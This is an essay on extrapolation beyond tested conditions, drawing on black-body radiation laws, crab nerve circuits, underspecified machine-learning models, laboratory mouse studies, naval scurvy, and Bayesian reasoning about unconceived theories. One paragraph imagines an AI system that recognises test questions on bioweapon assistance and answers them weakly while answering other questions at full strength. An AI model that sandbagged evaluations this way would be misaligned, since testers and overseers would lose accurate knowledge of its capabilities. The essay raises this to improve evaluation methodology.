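Pfister and Bühlmann use "interpolation" for conclusions about inputs in the tested range and "extrapolation" for conclusions about any other inputs. The range includes inputs that are possible but seldom drawn. By this definition, filling a wide gap in the middle of the data is also extrapolation, but it is usually safer than going past the edge.

Suppose we measure y = 1, 2, 3 and 4 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and assume that the slope of the curve is always between 0 and 2. At x = 2.5, in the gap between two measurements, y must lie between 2 and 3. At x = 5 it must lie between 4 and 6, and at x = 10 between 4 and 16. In this example, the uncertainty depends only on the distance to the nearest measurement. That distance is at most half the gap's width for a point in a gap, but it has no limit outside the measured range.

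Pfister and Bühlmann propose taking the limits on the slope from the data, by assuming that the slope outside the tested range stays between the shallowest and steepest slopes inside it. One can make the same assumption about the rate at which the slope changes. The resulting bounds widen with distance from the data, but they contain the true curve only if the assumption holds. They are narrowest when the slope varies least within the data, whether or not that pattern continues. The method fails for the pan of water, whose temperature rose by exactly 10°C a minute throughout the record. The steepest and shallowest slopes are the same, so the method gives 120°C with no uncertainty.

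An input can also lie outside the tested range even when each of its parts lies within its own tested range. Suppose an experimenter varies two quantities, u and v, from 0 to 10, but keeps one at 0 while varying the other. The rules y = u + v and y = u + v + uv then give the same result for every input she tests, because uv is always zero. When both quantities are 10, the first rule gives 20 and the second gives 120. The untested share of combinations grows quickly with the number of quantities. With three quantities and ten settings for each, changing one at a time covers 28 of the 1,000 combinations. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) derives what such data can identify about the untested combinations if the true relationship has a particular form.

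### Wien's law and Planck's law

Physicists in the 1890s had a formula for the radiation from black bodies, which absorb all the radiation that falls on them. The formula worked very well in the range they had tested. A black body's radiation depends only on its temperature, not on its shape or material. To approximate a black body, physicists used a heated cavity with a small hole.

Wilhelm Wien proposed his formula for this radiation in 1896, and Max Planck proposed a different one in 1900. Both depend on

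x = hf/kT,

where f is the frequency, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and h and k are constants of nature. Apart from a factor that is the same in both, Wien's formula is e^(−x) and Planck's is 1/(e^x − 1). As *Steps to the Planck Function* notes, ignoring the 1 in Planck's denominator gives Wien's formula. Dividing Planck's formula by Wien's gives

1/(1 − e^(−x)).

When x is large, e^(−x) is tiny and the two formulas nearly agree. When x is small, they differ greatly.

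| x | Wavelength at 1,500 kelvins | Planck's value compared with Wien's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 µm | 0.005% higher |
| 5 | 1.9 µm | 0.7% higher |
| 1 | 9.6 µm | 58% higher |
| 0.1 | 96 µm | 10.5 times as high |

A micrometre (µm) is a thousandth of a millimetre, and visible light has wavelengths of about 0.4 to 0.7 µm. An experimenter whose measurements were accurate to 1% and never went below x = 5 could not have distinguished the two formulas, however often she repeated the measurements.

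Wien's law also had theoretical support. Planck had derived it from the theory of electromagnetism and heat and told the German Physical Society that it must be true. According to *I didn't reflect much on what I was doing*, a history of his discovery, he had said that he could find no other suitable expression compatible with the second law of thermodynamics.

Wien's law had problems at longer wavelengths. *The Black Body and the Quantization of the World* (Hollandt, 2012) describes how researchers at the Imperial Physical Technical Institute in Berlin built an electrically heated cavity that reached 1,600°C. Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim used it to take measurements at wavelengths from 1 to 6 µm and found that the results departed further from Wien's law as the wavelength and temperature increased. Another physicist, Friedrich Paschen, had always found exact agreement with the law.

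The disagreement showed up in the number c in Wien's formula, which should be the same for all wavelengths and temperatures. Rubens and Kurlbaum (1901), in *On the Heat-Radiation of Long Wave-Length Emitted by Black Bodies*, report that Lummer and Pringsheim had to raise c from 13,900 at 1.2 µm to 16,400 at 5 µm to fit their data. At 17.9 µm, the c they needed rose from 17,200 to 27,600 as the cavity got hotter, so no single value worked.

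Even at long wavelengths, a narrow range of temperatures could hide the failure of Wien's formula. In 1898 a student named Beckmann measured radiation at 24 and 31.6 µm from bodies no hotter than about 600°C. Wien's formula fitted his results if he set the constant c to 26,000, far above the value of about 14,500 that worked at short wavelengths. Rubens and Kurlbaum attributed the good fit to his limited range of temperatures.

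They therefore extended the range in both directions. To isolate long waves, they bounced the radiation off several crystal surfaces in a row, because certain crystals reflect a narrow band of long wavelengths strongly and other wavelengths weakly. Four fluorite surfaces left waves of 24 and 31.6 µm, and six rock salt surfaces left waves of about 51 µm. They used bodies at temperatures from −188°C, reached with liquid air, to nearly 1,500°C. The product of wavelength and temperature, which determines x, reached three times the highest value in earlier experiments that had separated the wavelengths with a spectroscope.

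The instrument was at room temperature and measured the difference between the radiation it received and what it gave off. When the body's temperature rises from 1,000°C to 1,500°C, the reading at 51.2 µm should increase by 12% according to Wien's formula and by 52% according to Planck's, using the modern value of c. Rubens and Kurlbaum found that above 0°C the readings rose in proportion to the temperature difference between the body and the instrument, which gives an increase of 51%.

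Rubens told Planck about the result on 7 October 1900, and Planck found his new formula the same day. In *On an improvement of Wien's equation for the spectrum*, Planck (1900) conceded that Wien's law was at most a "limiting case" and owed its simple form to the restriction to short wavelengths and low temperatures. He also explained the error in his earlier argument that theory singled out Wien's law. After reconsidering one step, he could construct other expressions that seemed to meet all the theoretical requirements just as well. Kyle Stanford worries that scientists overlook alternatives in this way.

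The long-wavelength measurements ruled out Wien's formula and two others, by Max Thiesen and Lord Rayleigh. Planck's formula matched the measurements almost perfectly, but so did one by Lummer and Eugen Jahnke, which had two exponents adjusted to suit the data. These two formulas differ at short wavelengths. If we scale them to agree where the radiation is strongest, Planck's formula gives about 27 times as much radiation as the other for red light of 0.6 µm from a body at 1,000 kelvins. Planck also gave his formula a theoretical basis that December, when he derived it by allowing only certain separate amounts of energy.

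### Nerve circuits under heat and acid

Changing the conditions can distinguish competing formulas for the same behaviour, as it did with the radiation laws. It can also reveal differences between hidden parts, as in a small nerve circuit in crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives stomach muscles. Three groups of nerve cells fire one after another in a repeating cycle.

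Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely connection strengths and cell properties must be set to produce this rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model cells with seven connections. They set each connection to one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. They also used five versions of each of two cells and six versions of the third. Of these ten features, six had five options and four had six, which gives 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits. They simulated all of them.

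About 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, using recordings from 99 lobsters to set normal ranges for 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original total. They included all 150 possible combinations of cells, and six of the seven connections still covered their full range of strengths. Two circuits with very similar rhythms differed by at least a factor of three in every strength the researchers compared.

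An even stricter test barely changed this. Hundreds of circuits still matched each of three chosen rhythms to within 10% on all 15 features, and most of the connections still varied over their full range. The rhythm did limit one connection, which exceeded a fairly low strength in only 0.1% of the 452,516 circuits. That connection is also weak in real animals.

These circuits were simulated, and Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether a database of models is suitable for finding out how much real circuits vary. Experiments have since provided some direct evidence. Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that many of the important properties vary between animals by a factor of two to six.

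If animals with similar rhythms have different circuits, conditions far from normal might reveal the differences. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) tested this in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*. They removed the nerve circuit from 14 Jonah crabs, used a drug to isolate the cells that set the pace, and warmed those cells from 11°C to 31°C. In the sea, these crabs experience daily temperature swings between about 8°C and 24°C.

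The rhythms sped up as the temperature rose to 19°C, and the differences between animals did not grow significantly. At higher temperatures, these differences grew sharply. Three of the circuits kept speeding up to 31°C, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped. Of the seven that stopped, some had oscillations that gradually shrank to nothing, while others switched abruptly between full oscillation and silence.

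Rinberg and colleagues then built a simple mathematical model of the pacemaker, in which heat affects some electrical properties of the cell more than others. Versions with slightly different settings behaved almost identically at 11°C but very differently at high temperatures, and the settings at 11°C determined how each version failed. Hidden differences of this kind could therefore produce the results, but Rinberg and colleagues did not measure them in the 14 crabs.

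Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, changed the acidity instead. They bathed the stomach circuits of 15 crabs in salt water at a normal pH of 7.8, then changed the pH in steps, down to 5.5 and up to 10.4. A lower pH means more acid, and at 5.5 the concentration of hydrogen ions is about 200 times normal. The rhythm generally survived between 6.1 and 8.8. At 5.5, 14 of the 15 circuits stopped firing, while at 10.4 some kept a strong rhythm and others became slow and weak. Of the 15 circuits that drive the heart, only 6 became less rhythmic at 5.5, and 3 kept a normal rhythm at every pH.

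Haley and colleagues think the variation between animals almost certainly comes from differences in their circuits, though they inferred this from the behaviour. Some of the variation was already visible under normal conditions, since circuits that were slow at normal pH tended to stay slow at the extremes. All the animals had a healthy rhythm at normal pH and temperature, but the experiments showed that such a rhythm does not predict how a circuit will fail.

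Knowing that a circuit tolerates heat and acid separately does not settle whether it tolerates them together. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, warmed circuits from 29 crabs, 15 at normal pH, 8 in acid and 6 in alkaline water. The acid was at about pH 6.3, which the circuits in the earlier study had generally tolerated. Below 23°C, the timing of the bursts was much the same in all three groups. At 23°C, 2 of the 8 circuits in acid had an abnormal rhythm more than 5% of the time, while none of the 15 at normal pH did so below 25°C. By 35°C, the experimenters had stopped recording from 7 of the 8 circuits in acid and 4 of the 15 at normal pH because the rhythm had broken down so badly.

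### Models that score alike

Similar cases are common in machine learning. A developer usually trains a model on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest, known as held-out data. Because both parts come from the same source, a good score mainly shows that the model performs well within the tested range.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The models may differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as their random starting values. The researchers found that such models can behave very differently in real use, and gave examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, predicting patients' risks from health records, and genetics. A developer who treats the models as interchangeable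 may therefore choose a poor one.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately looked for alternative models by training several on the same data and forcing them to use different patterns. They found useful patterns that ordinary training had ignored. Combining the patterns in a single model improved its performance on data from other sources. But they concluded that scores on familiar data cannot show which model will do best elsewhere without further assumptions.

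A small experiment in McCormick's 2026 study shows how this happens. He simulated 6,000 offspring of crosses between two hybrid pea plants and trained 60 small neural networks to predict an offspring's appearance from its parents' appearance. The networks differed only in their random numbers. He then tested them on a cross that was not in the data, between a hybrid and a wrinkled green plant. Under Mendel's account, each of the four types of pea has a probability of 1/4 in this cross.

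McCormick measured disagreement by adding up the differences between each network's four probabilities and the average for all the networks. Among networks with nearly the best score on held-out data, the total averaged 0.095. When he added examples of the missing cross and labelled the type of each cross, the average fell to 0.029. So some of the disagreement came from the missing data, and choosing the networks with the best scores had not removed it.

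The networks were much closer to one another than to the correct answer. On average, those trained without the missing cross gave round yellow offspring a probability of nearly 1/2, when the correct figure is 1/4. If we add up the errors in the four average probabilities, as McCormick did for the disagreements, the total is at least about 0.5, or five times the typical disagreement. Every plant in their training data had round yellow parents, and more than half of the offspring were round and yellow, so the networks seem to have carried much of that pattern over to the new cross. Comparing the answers of many trained models can reveal that the data leave a question open, but close agreement may only mean that the models generalize in the same way.

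The same reasoning applies to tests of AI systems. Suppose testers use only a fixed set of questions to judge whether a system can help someone make a biological weapon. If it answers them well, it might still be a lookup table containing only the answers to those questions. If it answers them badly, it might be recognising test questions and passing them to a weaker component, while answering other questions at full strength. Both systems are deliberately far-fetched, but each fits its test results perfectly, so anyone who rules one out, as most people would the lookup table, is relying on some other belief about how AI systems work. People with different beliefs can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Showing that a system trained on one set of data also does well on a second doesn't remove the problem, because it might not do well on a third. Testers can make their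 conclusions easier to check by stating which untested inputs they mean to cover and why they expect the system to treat those inputs like the tested ones.

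## Variables that never changed or that nobody knew about

A list of untested inputs can include only inputs that someone has thought of. It may well omit an input that would affect the outcome if it changed, because nobody has a reason to notice a variable that never changes.

Suppose an outcome y depends on an input x, which the experimenter varies, and on another variable L, so that y = f(x, L). If L had the value L₀ in every trial, the data can reveal f(x, L₀) and nothing more about f. Any function g with

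g(x, L₀) = f(x, L₀) for every tested x

fits the data just as well. One way to build such a function is to pick any function h and let

g(x, L) = f(x, L) + (L − L₀) × h(x, L).

The added term is zero whenever L = L₀. For example, if y was 3x in every trial and L was always 1, the true rule could be 3x, 3xL or 3x + 50(L − 1). At x = 2 and L = 2, these rules give 6, 12 and 56. More trials at L = 1 would not narrow the choice, as with lever C in the three-lever box. Pfister and Bühlmann's method of borrowing slopes from inside the data doesn't help either, because a slope with respect to L can't be estimated from data in which L never changes.

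If L only adds an amount that doesn't depend on x, an experimenter who kept L at 1 would still be right about the effect of x. For example, under the rule 3x + 50(L − 1), raising x by 1 adds 3 whatever L is. Under the rule 3xL, raising x by 1 adds 3L, so her result holds only at L = 1. Statisticians call this second case an interaction. Both rules equal 3x when L = 1, so her data can't distinguish them.

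### The smell of the experimenter

Students in Jeffrey Mogil's laboratory at McGill University were injecting an irritant into the feet of mice to study pain, but some of the mice seemed to feel nothing. The students thought something was wrong with the injection. Science (2014) reported that the mice that showed no pain were those male students had handled.

The researchers injected a rat or mouse, then sat nearby reading while a camera filmed the animal's face. They scored its grimaces from 0 to 2. The results were inconsistent until they separated the sessions by the experimenter's sex. With a man in the room, scores were on average 36% lower than with a woman or with nobody. A T-shirt worn by a man had the same effect, unless a woman's T-shirt was beside it. Bedding from unfamiliar male animals also lowered the scores. The smell caused stress, which dulled the pain.

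According to Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents*, Mogil's Swedish collaborators repeated some of the experiments and got the same results. The details are less certain. McGill University suggested that men could wait in the room before testing, because the effect of their presence wears off. But a later study, *Sex-specific stress and biobehavioral responses to human experimenters in rats*, found that the effect lasted for all 14 days and that the rats' responses to T-shirts were uneven.

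Mogil called the experimenter's sex "a confounding factor, but not a fatal one". Whether it is a confounder in the strict sense depends on how a laboratory assigns its staff. Suppose an untreated mouse scores 10 on some pain scale with a woman present and 6.4 with a man, and a painkiller brings the score down to 6 in both cases. (Apart from the 36% difference, these figures are invented.) The drug appears to reduce pain by 40% in a laboratory where a woman runs every session, but by only 6% in one where a man does. Each laboratory gets consistent results and has no sign that they depend on the experimenter's sex.

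A confounder varies along with the input. If men tested all the treated mice and women tested all the untreated ones, an injection of salt water would appear to reduce pain by 36%. That conclusion would be false even under the conditions of the experiment, whereas the all-male laboratory's 6% is correct for mice when men are present.

If men and women shared the sessions at random and nobody recorded who was there, the experimenter's sex would act as noise. Untreated mice would sometimes score 10 and sometimes 6.4, and the scatter would suggest that something was missing from the record. Mogil's laboratory was closer to this position, which helps to explain how it found the effect. An all-male laboratory would have had no such scatter, so its data could not have shown whether the experimenters' sex mattered.

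Some variables never change because researchers choose not to vary them. A team that tests only male mice knows it has left out females and can list this as a limitation, which warns readers who care about females. Before 2014, hardly anyone would have listed the experimenter's sex. A team could have warned that unknown factors might matter, but that warning applies equally to every experiment, so it doesn't help a reader decide which results to doubt.

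Researchers can still write down facts that they have no reason to think important. Mogil advised that papers at least state the sex of the experimenter. If each laboratory keeps that variable fixed, but at different values, someone who compares their papers can discover that it affects the results, which no laboratory could have found alone.

### One protocol, three laboratories

In the 1990s the behavioural geneticist John Crabbe and two colleagues tested whether differences between mouse strains would stay the same from one laboratory to another. They studied eight strains in Portland, Edmonton and Albany and made everything they could think of identical. A later review, *Can animal data predict human outcome?*, mentions that the mice left the same supplier on the same day and that the experimenters in all three places wore the same kind of gloves.

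The results, published in 1999, still differed between laboratories, and some of the differences between strains also varied by laboratory. In a later account for the National Academies, Crabbe wrote that such interactions occur even when nobody can identify the exact environmental source. One candidate was the experimenter in Edmonton, who was allergic to mice and wore a respirator throughout. But the laboratories differed in many ways at once, so the comparison showed that at least one of those differences affected the results without identifying which.

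Newer studies have controlled several of the obvious possible causes, yet results still differed between laboratories. Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues (2023), in *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, sent the same woman with the same equipment to six Swiss laboratories. A statistical procedure could still identify which laboratory had tested a mouse from 14 measurements 66% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Mallien, Munk and colleagues (2026), in *Laboratory conditions matter*, divided littermates among four laboratories to compare mice housed alone with mice housed in groups of four. Despite harmonised procedures, the differences between sites were substantial, while the type of housing had little consistent effect. Researchers at only one of the four sites found wounds on their group-housed males.

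### Whether to hold conditions constant

Experimenters normally try to keep everything constant except the variable they are studying. This removes confounders and reduces scatter, so they need fewer animals to detect an effect. It also means the experiment can't show whether the variables they held constant affect the result.

Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, explain how standardising conditions can make results harder to reproduce. If two strains differ only under the conditions of one laboratory, researchers who test them only under those conditions will attribute the difference to the strains. Perfect standardisation would make all the animals in a group respond identically, so the experiment would in effect be a study of a single case. They propose deliberately varying conditions within each experiment,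 which they call heterogenisation.

The early evidence for this remedy was disputed. Two years earlier, members of the same team had regrouped mice from past experiments into more and less varied samples and found that the varied samples gave more consistent results. A new experiment then deliberately varied two conditions, and its four repetitions agreed almost perfectly. In 2013 critics reanalysed that experiment. The original analysis had treated 36 behavioural measures as independent, although many were strongly correlated. For example, a mouse at the edge of an arena cannot also be in the centre. After grouping the related measures, the critics detected no difference between the two designs. Würbel, Richter and Garner (2013) published a reply.

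By then the team had run a harder test, in which six laboratories each compared two strains using 64 female mice. In the standardised half of the study, every mouse was 12 weeks old and had nesting material. In the other half, the mice were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or climbing structures. The varied design slightly improved agreement between laboratories, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for cage position. The laboratories disagreed a great deal in both designs. In Giessen, mice of one strain explored a new object for much longer than mice of the other strain, but in Zürich they explored it for less time.

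Later attempts did no better. Von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022), in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, used three experimenters per laboratory instead of one, and the results from their three laboratories agreed no more closely. Jaric and colleagues varied where the mice had been bred, and differences between laboratories accounted for 15.3% of the variation in both the standardised and the mixed groups.

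Spreading an experiment over several laboratories has worked better, at least in simulations. In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) took 50 published studies of whether cooling reduces brain damage after a stroke in rodents. They treated the average result, a 48% reduction in damaged volume, as the true effect. They then simulated new experiments with 24 animals each and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each one, which should contain the true effect 95% of the time. When all 24 animals came from one laboratory, the interval contained the true effect only 48% of the time. This rose to 73% with two laboratories and 87% with four.

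More animals in a single laboratory made matters worse. To see why, suppose the true effect varies between laboratories with standard deviation τ, and that individual measurements vary with standard deviation σ. The error of an average over N animals, spread evenly over k laboratories, has a variance of roughly

τ²/k + σ²/N.

Adding animals shrinks only the second term, σ²/N. If τ is 10 percentage points and σ²/N is 25, the typical error with one laboratory is √(100 + 25), or about 11 points. Using four times as many animals would reduce it only to about 10. The calculated interval would still become half as wide, because it ignores τ. Splitting the original number of animals among four laboratories would reduce the typical error to √(25 + 25), or about 7.

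The simulated laboratories also differed in known ways, such as the species they used, so these figures do not isolate the effect of unknown variables. Adding laboratories works better than adding experimenters or breeders, plausibly because it changes conditions that researchers have not thought of. A researcher who varies conditions one by one has to think of each one first. Moving to another building changes the noise, the air, the bacteria and much else at once, although any conditions that all the buildings share stay the same.

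Standardisation can still be useful. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* cites a study of drug effects in mice in which a common protocol substantially reduced the differences between laboratories. But a common protocol may do this by fixing the same variable at the same value in every laboratory, in which case their agreement would be real but would depend on that value.

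### Lemons, limes and steamships

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different remedy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice generally in the 1790s, and scurvy almost vanished from its ships.

In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies. Nobody had yet discovered vitamin C, which prevents scurvy. The change didn't look important, because people called both juices "lime juice" and many doctors thought the protection came from acid, which limes have in plenty. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was close to useless.

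Steamships had shortened the navy's voyages, so it did not find this out. Scurvy takes one to three months to appear in someone who eats no vitamin C, and crews now reached port and fresh food before that. On such a voyage, they avoided scurvy whether they drank lemon juice, lime juice or plain water.

| Voyages | Juice | Time without fresh food | Scurvy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing ships after the 1790s | lemon | long | rare |
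| Steamships after the 1860s | lime | short | rare |
| Polar expeditions after the 1860s | lime | long | frequent |

Until the polar expeditions, the navy had plenty of experience with the first two rows and almost none with the third. Anyone could have checked a ship's log to see how long the crew had gone without fresh food, but nobody had a reason to think that the value of the juice was going untested.

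In 1875 George Nares led a naval expedition towards the North Pole. The men drank their lime juice all winter, but scurvy broke out soon after they set off with sledges in spring. An official committee blamed the sledge parties for leaving the juice behind. On a British expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s, men who lived ashore ate fresh bear meat and stayed healthy without lime juice, while men on the ship drank the juice and fell ill. Some doctors concluded that fruit juice had never been the cure, and that scurvy came from tainted tinned meat. The failure of lime juice discredited lemon juice too, because the records used the same name for both.

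### Theories that nobody had thought of

The doctors who argued about tainted meat and missing juice were choosing between explanations that were all wrong. Kyle Stanford thinks scientists have usually been in this position when they settled on a fundamental theory. He set out his argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) and summarises it in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on underdetermination.

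Kyle Stanford argues that whenever scientists decide whether to believe a theory, there is probably a very different theory that nobody has thought of and that the existing evidence supports about equally well. Later evidence may distinguish the two theories, but by then scientists may have overlooked another. For instance, the evidence that Aristotle's followers had also fitted Newton's mechanics, and the evidence that Newton's followers had also fitted Einstein's. Stanford claims that this has happened in nearly every field, and infers that it is probably happening now.

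Kyle Stanford's most detailed cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules, and that these collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the same parts in the offspring. On this account, a child has its mother's nose because gemmules from her nose grew into the child's. Stanford argues that Darwin never conceived of the possibility that the two noses have a common cause, in hereditary material that both mother and child received.

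Francis Galton tested the theory by transfusing blood between rabbits of different breeds. The offspring showed no sign of the donors' traits. Darwin answered that he had never said the gemmules travelled in the blood. Galton then proposed that a fertilised egg contains a large stock of hereditary germs, of which a few develop into the body while the rest pass to the next generation. This stock gave parent and child a common cause, but the proposal assumed that the germs that built the body were used up.

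August Weismann, writing in the 1880s and 1890s, also thought that development uses up hereditary material. He believed that an embryo's cells share out the material as they divide, until a muscle cell has only what makes it muscle, while a reserve stays intact for reproduction. According to Kyle Stanford, Weismann failed to conceive of material that directs a cell without being used up. Biologists now know that nearly every cell keeps all the hereditary material and uses only part of it. This case seems weaker than Darwin's, because Hugo de Vries had suggested something similar in 1889 and Weismann discussed his work.

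Even if Kyle Stanford is right about the history, scientists today may be better at finding alternatives to accepted theories. There are far more scientists now, and Michael Devitt has argued that their methods and instruments have also improved. Stanford replies that modern science may have become worse at finding alternatives. Scientists now depend on peer review and competitive grants, which favour safe extensions of accepted theories, whereas Darwin could work on whatever he liked. Neither side has a good way to measure how many theories a community is missing.

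Anjan Chakravartty objected that a missed alternative does little harm if it keeps the parts of the old theory that people had good reason to believe. Galton's hereditary stock, for example, survives in some form in modern genetics. Kyle Stanford answered that we can pick out those parts only because we know which ones survived. Darwin and Weismann were often just as confident about the parts that later scientists rejected.

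In *Presume It Not* (2020), Aaron Novick and Raphael Scholl dispute the lesson Kyle Stanford draws from the heredity cases. Stanford's argument casts doubt on theories that scientists accept because they explain the evidence better than any available alternative. Novick and Scholl argue that biologists have long distrusted that kind of reasoning and wanted separate proof that a proposed cause exists and can produce its effect. They hold that pangenesis never passed this test, while twentieth-century genetics did. If they are right, the number of theories Darwin overlooked is weak evidence about the reliability of theories that did pass.

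Kyle Stanford limits his doubt and accepts, for instance, that fossils are the remains of living things. He also concedes that the historical record is fallible evidence and proves nothing about any particular theory.

### The probability of "something else"

Anyone who wants to put a probability on a theory has to leave room for theories nobody has thought of. Bayesians do this with a catch-all hypothesis, which states only that none of the listed theories is true. With theories H₁ to Hₙ, the catch-all H_c and evidence E, Bayes's theorem gives

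P(H₁|E) = P(E|H₁)P(H₁) / [P(E|H₁)P(H₁) + … + P(E|Hₙ)P(Hₙ) + P(E|H_c)P(H_c)].

Nobody can calculate P(E|H_c), the probability of the evidence given the catch-all hypothesis that something else is true. It is an average over all the theories the catch-all covers, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody has a list of those theories.

Suppose that H₁ has a prior of 60%, H₂ has 30%, and a catch-all for every other hypothesis has 10%. The evidence has a probability of 0.2 under H₁ and 0.02 under H₂. The probability of H₁ would rise to 95% if the evidence were impossible under the catch-all, rise to 82% if it were as probable as under H₁, and fall to 53% if it were certain. So the evidence could count strongly for H₁ or slightly against it, depending on its probability under the catch-all, which nobody knows.

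The odds between H₁ and H₂ are 20 to 1 in all three cases, because the catch-all cancels out of the comparison. In 1990 the philosopher Wesley Salmon recommended that scientists make only such comparisons. This avoids the unknown number but leaves the original question unanswered, because H₁ can be 20 times as probable as H₂ even when both are unlikely.

The catch-all's prior is also a problem. When someone invents a new theory, its probability has to come out of the catch-all's share. If 30% seems right for the new theory and the catch-all had only 10%, the earlier figures were wrong, and Bayes's theorem has no rule for correcting them.

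### When nobody can find an alternative

Physicists sometimes defend a theory by pointing out that many able people have looked for an alternative and found none. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger worked out when this counts as evidence in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). They introduce an unknown number Y, the number of alternatives that meet the accepted scientific constraints, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions. Their main assumptions are that

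- the more alternatives there are, the less likely the theory is to be right about future observations
- the more alternatives there are, the less likely scientists are to find none
- finding none bears on the theory only through what it reveals about Y.

The failure may also mean that the problem is hard, so they include its difficulty as a separate variable, independent of Y. They prove that a failure to find alternatives raises the probability of the theory, provided that each of the first two effects is real over some range of Y's possible values. The proof doesn't apply to someone who is already certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

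Scientists' failure to find alternatives to a theory raises its probability more if they were likely to find any that existed. Suppose there are either no alternatives or three, with equal probability. With none, the theory is certainly right, and with three, it has a one in four chance of being right, so its probability starts at 62.5%. If scientists had an even chance of finding each alternative, they would miss all three only one time in eight, and their failure raises the probability to 92%. If their chance of finding each one was only 5%, they would miss all three 86% of the time, and the probability rises only to 65%.

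The argument also depends on the initial probability that there were no alternatives. If that was only 1%, then even the better searchers' failure to find one raises the theory's probability only from 26% to 31%. Kyle Stanford's history bears on both this initial probability and how good scientists are at searching. If past scientists usually overlooked good alternatives, then such alternatives are common and scientists are bad at finding them.

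Dawid answers this by looking at the record of the particular field instead of science as a whole. In particle physics, theorists had few good alternatives to the Higgs mechanism, and experimenters found the predicted particle in 2012, 48 years after Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism. Dawid uses this kind of record to argue for some confidence in string theory, which no experiment has tested directly. The physicist Carlo Rovelli objected in 2016 that such reasoning helps physicists decide what to work on but cannot replace a test. He pointed to supersymmetry, a theory that many particle physicists had confidently expected the Large Hadron Collider to support. By then the collider had been running for years without finding any of the particles the theory predicts.

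## Rare events and long runs without failure

A system that has run a million times without failing may be incapable of failing, or it may fail once in ten million runs. A clean record is strong evidence against a fault only if the fault would probably have shown up by now, and the same reasoning applies to a search that turns up no rival theories.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial. Suppose also that the trials are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke, we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

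1. If (1 − p)^n = 0.05, then n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
2. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.
3. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000. The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence, and it becomes 4.6 for 99% and 0.7 for 50%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends that researchers running small early trials of new treatments use a formula that works at any confidence level.

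Drug companies use the rule of three when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now require it. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure, the drug could still cause liver failure in as many as one patient in 1,000. Companies also use 3/n to classify how common a side effect is when it comes to light only after the drug goes on sale. Because 3/n is an upper limit and not an estimate, this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

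The rule assumes an endless supply of possible trials. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents have answered, hardly anyone is left who could have had one, but if only 10% have answered, many of the others may have. Similarly, someone who has tried all eight settings of the three-lever box has no untried settings left. For most systems, though, the trials are a tiny sample of the possible ones.

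A run without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but the probability that the system is safe also depends on how likely that seemed before the trials. Suppose a mechanism either never fails or fails on average once in a million trials. A million clean trials are certain under the first hypothesis and have a probability of (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 0.37, under the second. By Bayes's theorem, this record multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1/0.37, or about 2.7. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would now give the first a probability of 73%, or 95% after three million clean trials.

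If the second mechanism fails once in a billion trials, a million trials without a failure change the odds by only 0.1%. If it is one of Moore's machines with a counter, which works for exactly a million trials and then fails, those trials don't change the odds at all, because both mechanisms were certain to get through them without failing.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over its 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

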